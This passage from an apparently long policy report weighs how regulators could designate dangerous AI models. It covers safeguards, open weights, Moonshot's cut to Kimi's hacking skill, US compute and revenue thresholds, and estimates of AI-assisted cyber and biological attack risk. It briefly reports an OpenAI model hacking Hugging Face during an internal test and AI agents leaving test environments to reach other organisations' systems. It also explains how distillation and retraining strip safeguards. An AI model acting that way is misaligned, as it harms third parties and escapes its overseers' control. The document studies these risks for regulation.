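Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic more strongly about a threshold for AI research, which is met if the company's use of the model at least doubles its overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it. METR estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, though for a newer internal model. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A regulator would need a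 rule for cases where the confidence interval includes the cut-off, since the true figure could be on either side.

### Removing a skill instead of blocking it

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 4 November for anyone to download, so it could not rely on classifiers running on its own servers. Instead, it tried to make the model worse at hacking.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise as this training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from being rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

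To measure the effect, the company tested the released version and a version trained without the cuts on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

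The cuts made a limited difference. Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The new training would have added 57.2 points without the cuts, which removed 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement therefore came from training that Moonshot kept, probably because finding flaws draws on the same skills as writing good code.

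An attacker might also make up the difference by trying more often. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, solving 81% of tasks within three attempts would mean a success rate of about 43% per attempt. Five attempts would then solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the uncut version solved in three. In practice, the released model may be unable to solve some tasks however often it tries.

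### What published weights do to a likelihood assessment

Removing training data changes the weights, so every copy of the model has the reduced skill. A classifier that runs beside a model protects only the copies the developer hosts, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the classifier. The model may also have learned to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train many of those refusals away.

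The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that once weights are widely distributed, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. It also can't recall the copies. In June Anthropic was able to suspend Fable 5 and return it with a new classifier. But if someone finds a dangerous use for Kimi K3.1 Pro after people have downloaded the weights, Moonshot can fix only its own hosted service and later releases.

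In the earlier example, Fable and Mythos together let 300 dangerous requests through each year. If Anthropic's weights were published and the same people ran the model on their own computers without any refusals, all 10,200 requests would succeed, 34 times as many. More people would probably try, too. An assessment based on the hosted versions would be useless from the day of publication, but an assessment of capability would still be accurate.

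Someone with suitable data and enough computing power can reverse a reduction in capability by training the skill back in. That takes more work than running a model without its classifier, and a regulator could test how much more. Before accepting Kimi's lower score, the regulator could give a team a fixed budget to restore the missing skill and then use the restored model's score instead.

Developers can also get around a hosted model's safeguards through distillation, which means training a new model on the hosted model's answers. According to Anthropic, this can copy Claude's capabilities without the safeguards. Anthropic reports that the protections it uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data such developers collected by 90% to 99%. A regulator that relied on Fable's safeguards would still have to consider copies that Anthropic doesn't control.

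Moonshot justified the release by saying that it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" and that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. But criminals whom Fable blocks can't use its full ability, so a weaker model without safeguards may still be the most useful one available to them. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is a better comparison because it is also an open model, and Moonshot reports that it scored 85.7%. That suggests K3.1 Pro's weights would add little to what attackers could already download.

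An impact-only test would judge Kimi K3.1 Pro on its released benchmark score of 81%. With a threshold of 85%, the uncut version would have been in the class and the released version outside it, so Moonshot would benefit from making a change that stays with the model. With a threshold of 75%, both versions would be in the class, and Moonshot would have had to cut much further to stay out.

### Whether safeguards should count

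The argument for counting safeguards is that they affect how much harm people suffer. Anthropic reports that government testers called Fable 5's new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If a provider gets the same designation with or without such protection, the designation gives it no reason to pay for better classifiers or to accept losing customers when the classifiers block harmless work. A regulator would also spend effort on a well-protected model that it could spend on a badly protected one.

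However, the Commission rejects such exemptions because a provider outside the class could loosen its safeguards to please customers, and the regulator might find out only after an attack. Anthropic's changes in July, August and November were lawful and may all have been sensible, but if designation had depended on safeguards, each change would have required a reassessment. The AI Act's reassessment procedure, with its six-month wait, is far too slow for that.

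Requiring a provider to keep its safeguards at an agreed standard, test them regularly and report changes in return for an exemption would itself impose heavier duties, so the provider would in effect still be designated. A regulator could more simply keep the model in the class and reduce the other duties where the safeguards work well. Anthropic would then have lighter duties for Fable because of its classifiers, but would not get the same reduction for Mythos. It would lose the reduction for Fable if it published the weights.

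## Compute and revenue thresholds in American law and bills

California's and New York's frontier AI laws impose heavier duties on developers based on how much computing power they use in training and how much revenue they earn. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would do much the same. These rules apply automatically, so no official has to designate anyone. None of them measures how likely a model is to cause harm, so Fable's classifiers would not affect whether the laws apply to it.

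### One test in two states

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027 (Tam, *United States*). Both apply to a "frontier model", a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. New York defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a range of tasks (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The protein model ESM3 would probably not meet that definition, and even its largest version used about a hundredth of the threshold compute.

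A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Davis Polk explains that New York uses the same two figures and reserves its most onerous requirements for large developers. New York adds the condition that the company develops, deploys or operates the model in the state.

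Neither law requires anyone to estimate the likelihood of harm before it applies. SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York now has the same definition, limited to a single incident involving, for example, expert-level help with a weapon or a model that evades control. The word "material" may exclude negligible chances, but the definition only determines which dangers a covered developer must manage, not which developers are covered.

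### What revenue stands for

Revenue can indicate how easily a developer can afford compliance. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take about 1% of revenue at a company just above the $500 million threshold, but 10% at a company with $50 million in revenue.

Revenue can also indicate reach, since a company with more customers usually earns more. At $20 a month, about 2.1 million subscribers would pay $500 million in a year. But people who use a model for free or download its weights bring in no subscription revenue. The laws also count all of a company's revenue, including its affiliates'. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales would be a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model, even if nobody outside the company ever used the model.

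The revenue test therefore measures a company's ability to pay better than its reach, though it measures both imperfectly. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors and sold nothing could easily afford to comply with the duties, but it would stay out of the "large" class. A company whose revenue rose from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would enter that class only in 2028, because the laws use revenue from the previous calendar year.

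New York originally used a more direct measure of a developer's activity, its spending on computing. The first version of the RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. It exempted universities engaged in academic research, according to JD Supra. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue figure, which narrowed the class of developers covered. A start-up that had spent $150 million on computing and earned $50 million would have been a large developer under the first version but not under the second.

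Another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a revenue test that tracks a system's reach much more closely. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an operator that offers a system to others must have earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. Revenue from other business, such as a supermarket chain's grocery sales, wouldn't count.

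### Who the federal proposals cover

In early December 2026, Congress had three broader proposals for frontier AI before it: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None had become law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the bills share a structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations and the government could block dangerous models.

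The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, sorts companies into three tiers. The lowest covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company's revenue and spending on AI determine whether it belongs in a higher tier. On 19 November Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, released a summary of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force. The full text of that version was still unpublished on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the table uses the July bill's thresholds.

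| Law or bill | Compute test | Money test | Period for the money test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million | Previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Previous 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Previous 36 months |
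| AI Kill Switch Act | Training cost above $100 million | At least $500 million earned from the system | Previous year |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June draft would have excluded developers with revenue of $50 million or less. The July bill moved the revenue condition to the second tier. A laboratory with no sales would therefore have the basic duties, such as publishing a report on each new frontier model. It would avoid the heavier duties even if it had spent $3 billion on AI, because a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds.

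The July bill would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and aim to cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk". Because the bill defines catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", the official could consider likelihood when deciding which models and developers to cover, but only through a rule that applies to all developers.

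The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announces requirements for "frontier labs" but gives no compute or revenue figure. Hashim and colleagues describe Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a licensing regime for advanced models, also without giving a figure.

### Likelihood before a model is blocked

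Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, likelihood first matters for a particular model when an assessor judges whether its safeguards are adequate. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both.

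Under this definition, a model's benefits could justify a high risk of disaster. Suppose a model brings $20 billion a year in benefits and has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. An assessor who multiplied probability by damage would get an expected loss of $10 billion a year and could find the safeguards acceptable. The bill doesn't require this method, but it also doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster.

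According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A provisional order would require only a preliminary determination and last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a fresh finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order. The finding is a demanding, qualitative assessment of likelihood, made long after the compute threshold has brought the developer under the law.

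The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe a similar emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Their proposal would also require models to meet government safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues report that the secretary could block the release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, but the emergency power would apply almost immediately.

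Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary might be unable to justify an emergency order if nobody can tell whether a model's yearly chance of causing a disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and the model would stay on sale. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so the same doubt could keep the model off the market until its developer resolved it.

### How well compute predicts capability

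When a developer trains the same kind of model on the same kind of data, more compute usually produces a more capable model. The relationship is much weaker across developers, because their methods and data differ. It is also much weaker for individual skills. For example, Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill would barely change the count of operations used to train the model.

The relationship also shifts over time. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that developers need about a sixth as much compute each year to reach a given capability. A capability that takes 10^25 operations now would then take:

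- after one year, 10^25 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10^24
- after two years, 10^25 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^23

A threshold of 10^26 would have to fall just as fast to keep covering models with the same capability, to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The sixfold figure is uncertain, but even if efficiency only tripled each year, the threshold would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 within two years.

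This is already happening with Anthropic's models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. If Anthropic counts operations as the statutes do, some of the most capable models in the world are not "frontier models" under California or New York law.

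Anthropic would probably remain a frontier developer, since "most" implies that some of its models passed the threshold. But that wouldn't bring its other models under the rules. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as harm from a frontier model, and the FRONTIER Act requires a safety framework only for the developer's frontier models. A company could therefore have heavier duties for an older model that used a lot of compute than for a better one that used less.

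The FRONTIER Act would make this hard to correct. It directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but allows only increases. Raising the threshold makes sense if the main worry is that cheaper chips will bring small companies under the law, but the Under Secretary would need the power to lower it if the worry is missing a dangerous model.

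The AI Kill Switch Act's threshold, a training cost above $100 million at American cloud prices, would also become outdated. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the amount of compute needed to reach the threshold would rise even as developers need less compute to build equally capable models.

### Counting fine-tuning and earlier models

Both state laws and the July version of the FRONTIER Act count the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning of the same model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later releases two updates, each built on the last, using 1.5 × 10^25 and 1 × 10^25. The total is 9.5 × 10^25 after the first update and 1.05 × 10^26 after the second, so the second update is a frontier model even though the original wasn't.

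Counting compute works less well when two companies share the training. Suppose one publishes the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25, bringing the total above 10^26. Under the New York definition in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. On that wording, the model would be a frontier model, but neither company would be its frontier developer.

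Distillation is a larger gap, because the definitions don't count a large model's training run toward the total for a small model trained on its answers. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing. The definition that replaced it matches California's, which doesn't mention distilled models.

### The defence of a compute threshold

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that regulators can use it before a model exists, so a law can apply from the day training begins. Benchmark scores require at least a partly trained model, and user numbers require a released one. A model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's did when it hacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that incident, but the bill seems not to cover incidents like it. Broadband Breakfast reports that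 the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

A count of operations also leaves little to dispute, because a developer's own records show how much compute it used. MetLife and FSOC, by contrast, spent years disputing what would happen if the insurer became distressed. But outsiders can't easily check a developer's records. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models had typically been too high, so a regulator who relied on them would have put some models in the wrong class. A state needs access to the developer's logs to enforce the threshold.

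The threshold is also easy to apply, and it spares thousands of small developers from testing models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Koessler and colleagues accepted compute as a first filter. Including some harmless models in a first filter does little harm, because later tests will clear them. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because nobody will then test it. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below its compute threshold. The definitions in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the July FRONTIER bill provide no other way to cover a model that falls below their thresholds.

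### Designating the developer instead of the model

The EU classifies models, while the American laws and the FRONTIER Act put their heavier duties on a class of developers. Many of those duties concern how a company works, including who is responsible for safety, how it protects its models' weights and how quickly it reports an incident. A company can't sensibly have incident procedures for a model just above the threshold and none for a model just below it.

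A developer's status also lasts longer than a model's. Anthropic released several Claude models in 2026, and a regulator who classified each one would have had to repeat the process every few months. Dividing a model into two versions, like Fable and Mythos, wouldn't help a company stay below a company-wide threshold. Designating the developer makes it easier to regulate models that never go on sale. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

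Spending is probably a better indicator than training compute of whether a company is at the frontier. A company's AI spending over three years covers failed runs and small experiments as well as final models, and those experiments produce efficiency gains. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, while reporting that frontier models needed less of it. A company that learned to train the same model with a sixth of the operations would still have paid for the research, so its spending would show that it was at the frontier even if its largest training run no longer did.

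The FRONTIER Act's spending test doesn't fully use this advantage, because it applies only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent $12 billion on AI but kept every model below that level would have no duties under the bill. The test also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer just under $1 billion could stay out of the large tier by spending less on either.

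A test based on the developer's size would still miss a small company with a dangerous model. Biohub could release a far more dangerous successor to ESM3 without spending close to $1 billion, and another company could distill a leading model on a modest budget. Lowering the financial thresholds enough to cover such companies would also cover many harmless ones. A regulator could instead keep the large-developer category and add a separate power to designate individual models from any developer, based on evidence of what they can do.

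## Attempts to estimate the likelihood of AI-assisted attacks

American and European lawmakers leave likelihood out of the rules that decide which models or developers face heavier duties. Whether they could include it depends on how well a supervisor can estimate it.

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. American aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues considered risk thresholds the right kind of limit in principle, because they concern harm itself. But capability is easier to evaluate than risk, so they advised companies to use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the latter.

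The risk estimates were doubted for several reasons. There were few past incidents to learn from. Companies knew what their models could do and who used them, while governments knew more about attackers. Companies also had an incentive to keep their estimates low.

Since then, researchers have published numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, an estimate of the current cost of cybercrime, and a large laboratory trial. Company policies have changed less. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists the few policies that include numbers in their thresholds for cyberattacks. The AI company Magic uses a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack and xAI uses 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, neither of which is a probability.

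### From attackers to damage

A risk model divides an attack into parts that are easier to estimate separately:

expected yearly damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 1,000 criminal groups could carry out a certain kind of attack, and 10% of them try once a year. Without AI, 2% of the 100 attempts succeed. With a model's help, 3% succeed, so the model adds one successful attack a year. If each causes 10 million euros of damage, the added expected loss is 10 million euros a year.

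Now suppose that the true value of each input could be three times higher or lower.

| Input | Central value | Plausible range | Extra attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1,000 | 333 to 3,000 | 0.33 to 3 |
| Share that attack | 10% | 3.3% to 30% | 0.33 to 3 |
| Rise in success rate | 1 percentage point | 0.33 to 3 points | 0.33 to 3 |
| All three together | | | 0.04 to 27 |

The last row ranges from one extra attack every 27 years to more than two a month. The three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the realistic range is narrower. If each input's range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are independent, the combined 90% range is roughly 0.15 to 6.7 extra attacks a year. A threefold uncertainty about the damage per attack widens the range further, putting the expected loss between 1.1 million and 90 million euros a year. A regulator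 with a cut-off of 5 million euros could not tell whether to designate the model, because the cut-off falls within that range.

AI could also encourage more groups to attack. If the model raised the share of groups that attack from 10% to 15%, there would be 4.5 successful attacks a year, 2.5 more than without the model.

The answer also depends on whether the baseline includes help from other models. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include their rivals' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

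### Asking experts for the numbers

Attackers don't publish their failures, so researchers ask experts for many of the inputs to likelihood estimates. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group with AI would be to succeed at creating and using malicious software, one step in an attack on a large company. They told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without AI, then showed them five problems from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking-competition tasks, in order of difficulty. For each problem, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that problem but nothing harder.

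The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for models that could solve the hardest problems. Seven experts answered every question in the two-hour workshop, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question.

The experts worked in two groups. One thought that a model that solved hard problems would help criminals a great deal, because many of them lack technical skill. The other thought that real attacks are messier than competition problems. For the fourth problem, the first group's final estimates were between 55% and 60%, while the second group's were 33%. Both groups knew what the model could do, so better capability tests of the same kind wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

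Models have since nearly mastered that benchmark. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the top score at about 93%. The pilot's higher range should therefore roughly apply to current models, but its width still reflects the disagreement between the two groups.

In a later, larger study from December 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of different attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts gave two rounds of estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. This scenario required up to 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons.

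The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. They agreed more closely about probabilities, perhaps only because a probability can't exceed 100%. Experts whose estimates were further from the group average did not reliably give wider ranges; the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

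For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model to simulate five experts. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's. Estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

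### When a wide range is narrow enough

A rough estimate can still show whether damage would exceed a threshold if the estimate's whole range falls on one side of it. Anterola and colleagues estimate that giving the public access to a model with the hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. They compare this with the $1 billion in property damage used in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

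The estimate starts from the existing cost of cybercrime, which *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* explains that the figure covers stolen money, the cost of responding to attacks and spending on prevention, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion.

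The added damage is proportional to this baseline, so it would be about $14 billion at the low end of the range and $136 billion at the high end. The other inputs, such as how many more attacks AI would cause, are the researchers' own assumptions. Even at the low end, the added damage would fall to $1 billion only if those assumptions overstated it almost fourteenfold.

The model also leaves out how AI helps defenders. If AI-assisted defence offset three-quarters of the added damage from common crimes such as phishing, the total would still be about $31 billion. However, California's figure applies to a single incident, while most of the estimated damage comes from many small crimes. The estimate supports the view that public access would be costly, but provides little evidence about the chance of one catastrophic attack.

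The estimate is much less certain for a version restricted to vetted customers. Restrictions would have to cut the added harm to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring it below $1 billion a year. No public data show how often criminals pass identity checks, steal accounts or get around monitoring, so the researchers had to guess. Their estimate of the added harm is below $1 billion a year with the central baseline but above it near the top of the range.

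Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. They use this capability test as the trigger instead of the dollar estimate, and say the test would stand even if the estimates of harm changed.

Comparing the harm from two models requires less information than estimating the harm from either one. If the same criminals could use both models, the number of criminals and the damage per attack would be the same in both estimates, so the comparison would depend only on how much each model helps them.

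Even that difference can be hard to measure. Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. Two equally capable models would show a gap at least that large about one time in six, so a supervisor would need more attempts to rank Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The unknowns also don't cancel out when access to the models differs, as it does for Fable and Mythos.

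### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

There are far fewer data on biological attacks than on cybercrime, so researchers have directly measured AI's effect on one step towards an attack. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off.

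Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that model part of the process of producing a virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

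Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants with AI got further through most of the tasks, reaching 21 of the 22 monitored steps more often than the others. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% range is 0.74 to 2.62, where values below 1 would mean that AI hinders people.

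The trial's null result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because few people in either group finished the core tasks. A trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, given the internet group's success rate. The null result is stronger evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase on a typical task.

The trial also gives a reason to distrust expert forecasts. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, so they expected AI to more than double the success rate. Both predictions were too high.

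The models of December 2026 might give more help than those in the trial did. The trial's models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. The laboratory work itself also posed obstacles. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows manual skills better than text does. Better text alone might not remove that obstacle, though AI that watches through a camera and guides someone, or that operates laboratory equipment, might. To measure how much current models help, a supervisor would need to repeat the trial with them, but newer models would probably be available by the time an eight-week trial had been planned, run and analysed.

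Smaller tests show less clearly how the effect changes over time. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores on written laboratory plans by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97. The company judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the results had no uncertainty ranges, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance.

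Even a precise multiplier wouldn't give a supervisor the yearly chance of an attack. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely and changed nothing else, a baseline chance of 1 in 10,000 a year would rise by about 1 in 24,000, and a baseline of 1 in 10 million by about 1 in 24 million. Nobody knows which baseline is closer to the truth. The trial also supplied a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

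### Incident records as a source of base rates

Incident records could supply those starting points if they counted uses of a system (exposure) as well as harms. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the number of recorded incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use the system and how often each use causes harm. Only the last is a rate of harm, and estimating it requires both counts.

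Self-driving cars come close to meeting this requirement, because American rules require companies to report crashes and the industry publishes estimates of distance driven. Recorded crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles. A regulator who looked only at the number of crashes would have concluded that the cars were becoming more dangerous.

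Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern in American users' conversations with chatbots about suicide and self-harm. They estimate that these conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million between 2024 and 2025, while inadequate replies rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. These figures are much less certain, because the researchers applied OpenAI's data to every company's chatbot. Allowing for this, they give a 59% probability that replies became safer while use grew, and a 32% probability that the data show no clear trend.

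The researchers could not estimate a trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies. One dataset shows breaches there falling from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to changes in who supplied the data. No source separates attacks that used AI from those that did not, and failed attacks often go unreported. The researchers recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100. They also gave no estimate for deepfake scams.

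Disclosures in 2026 showed that AI agents had left test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Calculating how often this happens would also require the number of tests without such an incident.

Supervisors will learn of some incidents that the public does not. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and California requires frontier developers to report the most serious ones to the state. Neither law requires the reports to be published. The reports will help supervisors count harms, but supervisors will also need data on exposure.

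Four years without a certain kind of attack would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance of one is below about 53%. Even that calculation assumes that the chance stayed the same, although the models changed every few months.

### Which harms allow a useful estimate

| Harm | What a supervisor can estimate now |
|---|---|
| Inadequate chatbot replies about self-harm, crashes of self-driving cars | Rates good enough to rank systems, if companies supply figures for each one |
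| Fraud, ransomware and other common cybercrime | A wide range for the added damage |
| Biological attacks, catastrophic attacks on infrastructure, loss of control over AI | Neither a reliable ranking by likelihood nor a useful range |

OpenAI's data illustrate how models could be ranked by failure rate. Mengesha and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's figures for difficult conversations about self-harm that ChatGPT's default model gave inadequate replies about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The exact rates depend on how OpenAI chose and judged the conversations, but the differences are large enough to rank the models. Comparing them with another company's models would require that company to use the same test.

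For common cybercrime, supervisors have victim surveys, breach records and realistic tests of skill, but no count of attacks that used AI. They can say that a model's public release would probably add billions of dollars of damage a year, but not yet whether the figure is nearer $14 billion or $136 billion. They also can't yet reliably rank two models with different safeguards.

Estimates of how likely catastrophic harms are can't be checked against a record of past events. Anterola and colleagues apply their method to biological attacks but give no estimate, because nobody has observed how many people attempt such attacks with modern tools, how often those attempts succeed or how many people they would harm. Infrastructure presents a similar problem. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic attack on the American power grid would cause about 10,000 times as much disruption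 as any recorded cyberattack on a grid, so data on the recorded attacks can't show how likely a catastrophic one is.

Experts can still judge how likely such events are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put the chance of catastrophic harm over five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk if current trends continue. Catastrophic harm included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year. That is high enough to justify precautions, but the estimates cover AI as a whole, so a supervisor cannot use them to divide the risk between particular models.

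In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) accept that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear cutoff, and recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety. For biological attacks, a supervisor could apply that margin to a model's capability, which it can test, by requiring stronger precautions well before the model reaches the level that experts consider dangerous.

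## How far the bank model of risk fits AI

The Basel Committee ranks banks by the damage their failure would do, and considers likelihood only when it sets the capital surcharge. This approach seems to suit AI regulators in one respect, because they have much less evidence about likelihood than bank supervisors do. But it also depends on features of banking that AI lacks.

### One failure or many harms

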